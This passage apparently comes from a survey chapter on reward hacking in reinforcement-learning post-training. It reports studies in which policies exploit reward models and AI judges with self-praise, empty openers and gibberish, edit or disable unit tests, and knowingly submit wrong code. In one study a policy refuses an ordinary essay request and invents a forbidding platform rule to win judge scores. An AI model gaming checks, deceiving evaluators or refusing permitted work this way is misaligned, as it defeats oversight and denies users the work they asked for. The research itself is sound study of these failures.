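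The categories describe stages as well as types. A divergence that continues long enough becomes a collapse, and a team that stops early may see only a plateau. A delay can become a permanent loss if the training budget runs out or a KL penalty holds the policy back. Gupta and Joshi add that exploitation also depends on the model, since a policy too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it.

Their main conclusion is that an error's exploitability matters more than its rate. In the model where right answers earn a reward of 0.8 and exploits earn 1, exploits overtake right answers at time 9 if they start at 5 percent of answers, and at time 28.5 if they start at 0.1 percent. Making the exploit fifty times rarer makes the takeover take only about three times as long, because the ratio of exploits to right answers grows exponentially. A verifier that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand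 before training may therefore be more dangerous in a long training run than one that flips a tenth of its verdicts at random.

The rate matters more when exploits receive no more reward than correct answers. If the rewards are equal in the replicator equation, an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent, against 30 percent for correct answers, never exceeds about 0.3 percent of the total. Some errors also stay small in practice. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete program tests inflated the training reward, but the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps and held-out accuracy hardly changed. The evidence for the general rule is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

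## Exploiting reward models and AI judges

Reward models and judges make many errors that a policy can learn to trigger, because their scores depend on wording, tone and layout as well as content. Researchers knew by 2022 that too much training against a reward model made answers worse. Measuring the decline was expensive because it required new human ratings at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a policy against each proxy with PPO and scored its answers with both models. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold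 reward rose and then fell.

### Where the gold reward peaks

In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α and β are fitted constants, and the starting policy has a reward of 0. The slope of the curve is α − β · log d − β. It is zero at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is β · d*. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 20, with a gold reward of 0.90. If β is 0.15 instead, the peak moves out to a KL divergence of 106 and rises to 1.55. Gao and colleagues found that α was about the same for all sizes of proxy, while β shrank as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore gave a later and higher peak.

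The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula then also gives the shape of the gold curve over training. After twice as many steps as the peak took, the policy has kept 61 percent of its best gain. After 2.7 times as many, it is back where it started. A team that trained for three times the ideal number of steps would end up with a worse policy than it began with and the highest proxy reward of the run. (The formula does not hold at the very start, where it implies an infinite slope.)

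Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise is independent of the gold reward and both are normally distributed, it only shrinks the gain in gold reward, much as a verifier's random errors only slow learning.

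A KL penalty didn't improve the best gold reward in these experiments. It made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done, though the team warns that this may depend on the settings. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If the team retrained the proxy k times at equal distances and the constants stayed the same, the peak under the formula would be k times as far out and k times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail for large k.

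### What later work confirmed

The rise and fall also occurs without a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found it in direct preference methods, which train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The 2026 paper also points out that there was still no formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped, but their constants did not follow a clean trend.

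Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores, which run from 0 to 9, and then trained three policies against these smaller judges with GRPO. Judges that scored without first reasoning produced the pattern from 2022 at every size. Most policies eventually got the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained with, while their gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, and a KL penalty again failed to prevent the fall.

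Size is a poor guide to how well reward models from different families resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) describes a test of eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit typical weaknesses. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse in most categories than some models less than half its size. One model preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time when the bad answer simply left out expressions of uncertainty.

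### A judge with a known flaw

In these experiments, nobody knew in advance which errors the policy would find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the researchers choose the error. A first judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer shows a particular habit. The training reward is

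reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The program logs the two parts separately, so the difference between the proxy reward and the clean reward is exactly the bonus that the policy has collected.

The team used four habits, each rewarded with a bonus. The lexical bonus rewarded certain words, such as "empower" in one dataset and a closing "feel free" in the other. The tone bonus rewarded warm or reassuring closing phrases, and the format bonus rewarded a fixed layout, such as exactly three labelled sections. The self-praise bonus rewarded statements praising the answer itself, such as a final note that the response meets every requirement.

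Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on two datasets. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench contains medical questions. Each run used one habit, giving eight settings across the two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. The proxy and clean rewards stayed close together until hacking began. The proxy reward then kept climbing, while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

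A bonus of this size can hide a large drop in the clean score. Suppose the share of answers with the habit grows from 5 to 95 percent while the mean clean score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The plotted reward then rises from 0.625 to 0.925.

In the other two settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the two rewards did not diverge. Wang and colleagues suggest that these habits are rare in those tasks and that the policy might have found them in a longer run.

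### Dating the start of hacking

To find the step at which hacking began, Wang and colleagues required two signals to appear together. The first is the mean gap between proxy and clean reward. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers earned it. The second is the share of answers showing the habit, according to fixed text-matching rules, among those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. The gap depends on the second judge's verdicts and the share on the text itself, so requiring both makes a false alarm from a mistaken judge or a harmless use of the words less likely.

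Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the team combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 percent). For each of the 12 combinations, the team found the earliest step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, met their thresholds. The onset is the most common of these steps, or the earlier one in a tie. The range from the earliest to the latest step indicates how sudden the change was.

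| Dataset | Bonus | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The habit is more common in the high-scoring group than among all answers, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to get in, while one without it needs 0.99. This makes the second signal sensitive, which is useful for an early warning, but finding the habit in 30 percent of this group doesn't mean that 30 percent of all answers have it.

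People can recognise the habits reliably. Five of the researchers graded how visible the habits were in 120 answers, without knowing which training step each answer came from, and all five agreed on 85 answers. This agreement supports the descriptions of the habits more than the exact steps at which they began.

### Why some habits appear earlier and spread faster

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a habit accompanies good answers early in training. It is the odds that a good answer shows the habit, divided by the odds that a bad one does. If 20 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones show it, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5.

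Habits with higher ratios generally appeared earlier. This agrees with the covariance rule, under which traits associated with higher reward spread faster. The bonus is the same for every habit, but self-praise mostly came with poor answers, whose lower clean scores cancelled part of its advantage. A habit that often accompanies good answers spreads as the policy improves at the task, and the bonus adds to its growth.

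This explanation is based on only six runs, and the study's follow-up weakens it. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relation held. But at both bonus sizes, the lexical habit on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format habit on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88, and 0.87 against 0.95) and still appeared much earlier (at step 133 against 316, and 70 against 262). The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a habit is at the start.

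After onset, how fast a habit spread depended on how hard the pattern is to write. With a bonus of 0.5, the prevalence of the lexical habit on HealthBench rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. The format habit on VerInstruct took 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. When the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, it succeeded in 100 percent of trials for the lexical habit, 99 percent for tone and 95 percent for self-praise, but only 66 percent for format. A policy that often fails to produce the layout receives the bonus less often and has fewer successful outputs to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one difficult pattern.

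A larger bonus did not make the format habit spread faster. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, its prevalence reached 20 percent at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30 percent about 140 steps later. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of the effect of a larger bonus. The onset still came earlier as the bonus grew, at steps 316, 301 and 262. If the thresholds stayed the same, the onset rule would account for some of this shift, because fewer answers have to earn a larger bonus to open the same gap.

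### What the policies lost

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on outside benchmarks. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. A dash marks a setting without hacking.

| Reward in training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
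|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean judge only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Tone bonus | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Format bonus | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

All six models did worse on the task they were trained for than the model trained with the clean judge. Self-praise lowered scores the most, by 9.6 points on IFBench and 11.3 on HealthBench. Some of these losses barely showed up on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model and two points above the one trained with the clean judge. The researchers suspect that the model comparing the answers is biased toward some of the same habits.

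Two of the policies still ended above their starting point on HealthBench, at 44.4 and 43.2 compared with 42.8. Both runs would therefore have looked successful in a before-and-after test. The loss is visible only in comparison with a run trained on the clean reward, which is normally unavailable outside such an environment.

The "clean" judge lacks the added bonus, but it is the same model as the second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, and has biases of its own. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is acceptable when averaging over many answers, but it doesn't rule out a consistent preference in the judge. Gupta and Joshi also list the study among those whose main results rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

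### When a second opinion becomes the weak point

Policies also find similar flaws that nobody planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes maths training in which a rule-based checker looked at each answer first, and a small language model then rechecked the rejected ones in order to accept correct answers written in an unusual form. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 57.3 percent over several benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent with the rules alone.

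The researchers then trained the small model to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers, the share of correct ones it accepted rose from 49 to 62 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But around step 450 of the policy's training, the reward rose sharply and diverged from the score that GPT-4o, serving as the oracle, gave to answers from the same checkpoints. The oracle score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Even its best checkpoint reached only 55.6 percent, so training with the more accurate verifier produced a worse policy than training with the untrained verifier.

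A verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning did better. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle throughout. The researchers argue that a verifier is easier to mislead when it writes out its reasoning. However, prepared tricks also fooled the untrained verifier in tests, although the policy never exploited it in training. Empty symbols, for example, fooled it in 24 percent of cases. One run without hacking therefore doesn't show that a verifier is safe.

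### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a run in which the policy ended up writing only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarded them even though it had a reference solution for comparison. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of the outputs became "Thought Process:". They also cite a study in which five of ten seeds collapsed on maths problems, mostly to empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps.

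How often these tricks fool a judge depends on the set-up. Gupta and Joshi quote an average acceptance rate of 67 percent for such openers and symbols with the 72-billion-parameter judge. In the tests from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the same model accepted empty symbols 0.4 percent of the time. The difference is probably because the two studies used different tricks and instructions. A judge's published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with another prompt.

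With open-ended tasks, the rubric can also be at fault. In work by Mahmoud and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a weak judge scored medical answers against rubrics. Among the criteria for which the policy newly received credit, the share credited wrongly grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. This is direct evidence that the rate of wrong acceptances can rise within a run. With a strong judge it did not rise, but other judges who compared the answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78 percent of prompts. The policy had met criteria that left out much of what makes an answer good.

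### Scoring single steps of reasoning

Process reward models score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which should make it harder to earn reward with bad reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only these scores as the reward. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. The process reward model was at fault because it rated wrong solutions as nearly perfect. The low accuracy alone is unsurprising, since a policy this small was unlikely to solve many of these problems with any reward.

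The form of the exploit depended on how the reward model worked. A Skywork model estimates the chance of success, and the policy trained against it learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. A Qwen model checks for the first mistake, and a solution gets the score of its worst step. The policy trained against this model learned to write very little, since a solution with almost no content contains few mistakes.

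Tests on fixed answers were misleading. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores mostly changed by less than 0.1, which suggested that style didn't matter. But after training, rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43 percent of the gain in reward. The policy also exploited the Qwen model, which had resisted a direct search for text that would raise its scores.

The damage can be larger when the policy starts out good. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *VeriGate* (2026) experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths fell from 71 to 31 percent when a process reward model supplied the reward for whole answers.

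### DeepSeek's preference reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. As precautions, the company asked for each preference four times with the answers in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length. Despite these precautions, during training against this reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell.

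DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but the two curves alone don't establish that. The reward model never measured programming ability, so the policy could have become more helpful in conversation while losing some programming skill. Human ratings of the conversational answers would be needed to tell whether they had improved. Either way, the decline in programming was not visible in the rising reward.

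For the final model, DeepSeek used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, alongside rule-based rewards for maths and code. Over the whole stage, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The Arena-Hard gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had collected the preferences with Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

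### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Anthropic encountered the problem while training a model to audit other models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question a target model and find out whether it had a hidden behavior. They first used a reward that scored how concerning the findings were, then a yes-or-no reward on targets with a behavior planted in their instructions. The auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

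The team then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, which worked better. One likely reason is that an invented finding is easier to spot next to an investigation that did not produce it. The team also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When these targets made up half of each batch, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, where the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward didn't target it separately.

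Pairwise rewards can make the reward curve useless. If a judge compares all the answers in a group with one another and each answer's reward is its share of wins, the group mean is always one half, however good the answers become, because every comparison adds one win and one loss. Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges, and therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o. Their pairwise training took about six times as long as training with scores.

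### When the gold judge is fooled

Pairwise comparison didn't stop Liu and colleagues' policies from exploiting their judges, and neither did using judges that reason before they answer. The curves at first suggested that reasoning judges had solved the problem. When policies were trained against reasoning judges with four and eight billion parameters, the policies' gold score rose along with the training reward. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

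The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick throughout. Asked for an essay on personal habits, for example, the policy refused, saying that platform rules forbid writing essays. It then wrote a marker that appears to end the response, added a note praising the refusal and made up the text of a rule that forbids exactly this request. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers had rewritten its instructions several times to exclude the trick.

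The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares the answers, this policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. A second policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8 percent there and 86.2 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8. The second policy invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

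Accuracy on fixed answers did not predict which judges would lead to this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, using rubrics written by the gold judge, scored 89.7. Yet the gold score fell in the usual way when the policy was trained with the non-reasoning judge, and rose with the reasoning judge because the policy was deceiving the gold judge as well. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and reasoning judges trained without it led to the usual decline. Plausibly, this training copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the same answers fooled both.

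"Gold" therefore describes a model's role in an experiment, not its reliability. Gao and colleagues defined the gold model's score as the truth and stated that their set-up leaves out any difference between that score and what people want. They also expected their formula to fail once policies could manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. If the gold judge is better than the proxy, a falling gold reward is good evidence of exploitation. A rising gold reward only rules out exploitation of errors that the proxy makes and the gold judge doesn't. GPT-4o caught the single braces and the gibberish because it rarely made the small verifier's mistakes, but Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which it also accepted symbols and empty openers 15 percent of the time.

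## Exploiting tests, checkers and task environments

Developers can avoid many of the problems with judges by letting a program compute the reward. Answer checkers and unit tests don't give higher scores for a warm tone or self-praise. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for maths and code partly because they seemed hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi found the same confidence in an earlier survey, which argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, and in another study, which called exact matching of answers unhackable.

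When a rule-based checker accepts an answer in mathematics, the answer is usually correct. In tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99 percent of accepted answers were correct. The checkers' most common mistake was to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. This happened to 7 to 14 percent of correct answers in mathematics and more than 40 percent in general science. Such rejections slow learning but don't reward wrong answers. There are exceptions, such as a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

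Programs that score answers are less reliable when they can't simply compare an answer with a single known value. The tests may cover too few cases, the program may measure a surface property of the answer, or the policy may be able to alter the program that scores it. Even proof checkers are not fully reliable, because they confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

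### Incomplete tests

Wrong programs often pass the tests that researchers use for training. When one team gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 29 percent. Another team sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and for 28.5 percent of them found a wrong solution that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite both results, which describe the tests but don't show what a policy does when it trains on them.

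In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the effect on training directly by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, on 250 basic Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other half used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same, with five seeds and 400 steps of GRPO in each half. Zhang decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points on held-out problems as harmless.

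Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Zhang scored both policies on 292 held-out problems using the larger test sets, and they differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, well within the margin. The reward curves therefore showed a large gap between policies that performed almost equally. However, both policies improved by less than three points on the held-out problems, so any harm from training on the original tests would have been hard to detect.

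The policy did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests. About 15 percent of the accepted programs failed the larger test sets, both early in training and at the end. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and Zhang could predict on which problems they would earn reward by sampling 16 programs per problem before training (rank correlation 0.80).

The replicator equation predicts a constant share when right and wrong programs earn the same reward. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, shared weights still shifted the policy towards copying hints, probably because copying worked on every prompt. By contrast, exploiting a case that the tests miss in one Python problem does not help with the next. On the problem that produced wrong programs most persistently, the 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

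The larger test sets were also an imperfect standard. Zhang checked all 2,821 accepted programs that failed them and found that only 48 percent were really wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty or used an input that the task did not allow. For two other small models, the share that was really wrong was 45 and 63 percent. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the policies trained with the original tests ended 1.6 points lower, which suggests that this training may have hurt performance on such problems. However, five problems accounted for most of that gap, and it did not clearly recur in the other models.

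### Rewards for surface properties

A checker can also test the wrong property thoroughly. In a study by Helff and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, models had to find a logical rule that sorts examples into classes. The checker tested only whether each example ended up in the right class, so it also accepted answers that listed each example's class instead of giving a rule. One trained model did this on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks. In a training run with this checker, the proxy and true rewards diverged from about step 250, and by step 500 they differed by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale.

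In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted case citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. This proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 percent, which is chance level, to 7.2 percent.

After training, the share of the model's answers with a readable "yes" or "no" had fallen from 90 to 10.9 percent. The reward increased with answer length up to about 308 words, but the program cut every answer off at 256 tokens, and the verdict was supposed to come last. The verdicts the model did give were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent before training, although the 66 percent figure rests on about 35 answers. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a test with a higher token limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid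 a verdict or had only run out of space.

They also logged a true reward during training, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout, so it didn't reveal the collapse. On the test questions, the model was right on 50 percent and wrong on 40 percent before training, an average of +0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7.2 percent and wrong on 3.7 percent, an average of +0.035. The average hardly moved while accuracy fell by 43 points, because the model had mostly stopped answering.

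Many developers add points for good habits to a reward for correctness. Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a four-billion-parameter search agent trained this way. The agent answered questions by sending queries to a search tool. The main part of its reward was F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. The agent gained further points if the words of its answer appeared in the passages it had found, and lost points for many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

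Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent's average exact match on held-out questions (the share of answers identical to a reference) fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent, while its training score rose to about 0.50. By step 1,000, the agent was searching about once per question, and its grounding score, which measures its use of words from the passages, was about 88 percent. Wrong answers could earn all the extra points, and Verma concludes that the agent had learned to collect them without doing the harder work of answering correctly.

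Verma describes step 1,302 inconsistently. The timeline lists a collapse there, with answers running into the length limit, while the surrounding text gives it as the point where reward and accuracy separated. By the timeline's numbers, they had separated by step 1,000. Verma doubled the length limit, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the root cause.

The 6.9-point drop in exact match is convincing only if both scores came from the same evaluation. Two later evaluations of another checkpoint of this agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages that differed by more than that, 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not been able to reconcile them. Removing the extra reward points did not fix the training either, since a run with F1 as the only reward collapsed by about step 600, with the agent making far too many searches.

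A milder version of the problem appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). In single-seed runs, a reward that combined F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest exact match in training, 20.5 percent. A reward for exact match alone peaked at 0.216, with an exact match of 21.6 percent. The agents were about equally good, and most of the difference between the reward curves came from partial credit.

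### Environments that the policy can alter

Models that write software need permission to edit files, and sometimes those files include the tests that determine the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this situation on a small scale with the number puzzle that Pant and colleagues used for their curricula. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can change either file so that the test passes. The researchers keep the original puzzle, so they can compute the true reward exactly.

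When the team applied GRPO directly to eight open models, two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

The team then added distillation, a common preparatory step in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find an honest one. The team kept every solution that passed the test, as developers usually do. About 1.2 percent of the 15,599 remaining solutions were hacks.

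After distillation, the six models that had resisted still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement fine-tuning. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B soon began to, and their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent. The proxy reward kept climbing while the true reward collapsed. When the team removed the hacks from the examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. The difference came from fewer than 200 examples used before reinforcement fine-tuning began, and checking the model's behavior at the start of the reward curve would have revealed almost no hacking.

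The effect varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B never began hacking, and some smaller models hacked only modestly. Three small models began hacking earlier when hacks made up a larger share (5, 10 or 20 percent) of a fixed set of 2,000 examples.

Distillation also affected which exploit the models used. The distilled Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without distillation, changed the puzzle into one it could solve.

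The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the models could see some of the tests. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model classed 4 percent as cheating for the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 41 percent after both stages of training. The cheating solutions fitted the code to the visible tests instead of disabling them, so the model had learned more than how to disable tests. The monitor's agreement with human readers was moderate to substantial, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

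Reward hacking also depends on how often a policy can earn reward honestly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. The model's hacking rate rebounded after early failures and reached 99.9 percent, while it solved only 1.2 percent of the problems. Such rebounds were most likely when honest reward was scarce.

### What a policy learns before it hacks

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed the development of hacking more closely than any of these studies. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. The reward, or proxy score, was the share of tests that a submission passed in an incomplete test program. This program had three known loopholes that each let a submission pass without solving the problem. A complete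 test program, not used in training, gave the gold score. A submission counted as a hack if its proxy score was at least 0.8 and its gold score was below 0.1.

The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share of hacks approached 0.65. The replicator equation produces this pattern when exploits get more reward than honest answers. They did on most hard problems here, because an honest attempt that passes half of the tests gets half of the reward and a working exploit can get all of it.

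The gold pass rate began to fall well before hacks were common. Beigi and colleagues place the start of sustained hacking at step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least a quarter of the submissions were hacks. As the gold pass rate declined, the policy wrote more programs that satisfied the proxy but passed only some of the gold tests. These programs don't meet the definition of a hack, but they widened the gap between the two scores. A developer who waited for clear-cut hacks would have reacted about 60 steps later than one who watched the gold pass rate.

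To find out what the policy had learned by then, the researchers showed it a problem and a submission at each checkpoint and asked whether the submission solved the problem, whether the test program would accept it, and whether it exploited a gap in the tests. Two other language models rated the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the policy's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading the question. The table shows the step at which each ability appeared.

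| Ability | In the activations | In the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a submission is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the proxy accepts | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about an exploit | 96 | 103 |

The order is plausible, since recognising an exploit requires knowing both that a submission is wrong and that the tests will accept it. But the first two abilities would probably also develop in a healthy run, because a model that gets better at programming should get better at judging programs. Exploit reasoning is a more specific warning sign. It appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking, close to the peak of the gold pass rate, though the exact steps depend on the threshold the team chose.

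Beigi and colleagues combined the three ratings into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model showed all three abilities. They compared checkpoints with hacking rates below 5 percent. Twenty steps later, the rate had reached 37 percent for those with high scores but only 5 percent for those with low scores. The score therefore gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. It also revealed more than the policy's written reasoning, which omitted about a third of the exploit recognition found through direct questions.

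The policy's reasoning about its hacks also changed. When the researchers showed it known hacks at step 40, its reasoning treated 82 percent of them as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14 percent, and in 74 percent of cases the reasoning described the output as wrong. In one example from the study, the reasoning includes a statement that a submission doesn't solve the problem, but the model submits it anyway because it will pass the tests.

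At step 180, when about 40 percent of submissions were hacks, the team copied the policy and continued training each copy with a different reward. Closing two of the three loopholes moved the hacking to the remaining one, which accounted for 85 to 91 percent of hacks after another 60 steps. With the gold reward, the hacking rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the combined score barely changed. When the team brought back the faulty reward after 80 steps, the hacking rate returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

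The policy had a history of hacking, so its quick return to it is not very surprising. But the result shows that a policy can behave well for a period under a sound reward, with proxy and gold in agreement, and still retain its knowledge of an exploit. The score measures that knowledge, not an inclination to use it, as the copy trained on the gold reward demonstrates.

The team also tested whether the three abilities contribute to hacking or only accompany it. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a test program to exploit stayed almost the same (0.61 before and 0.59 after). The removal also produced more ordinary failures, so it would be an imperfect remedy. Checkpoints with a higher combined score gave more harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This correlation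 is weaker evidence than the experiment on activations because both quantities rise during training.

Both Zhang's study and Beigi and colleagues' study used incomplete tests, but hacking grew only in the second. Beigi and colleagues' loopholes worked on any problem, so a success on one made the same trick more likely on all the others. Their model was also about nine times as large, and their problems were harder. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the first difference fits best with what other experiments have found about shared weights. Beigi and colleagues could count hacks easily because they knew the loopholes in advance, which people running an ordinary project do not.

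### Models that hardly learn to hack

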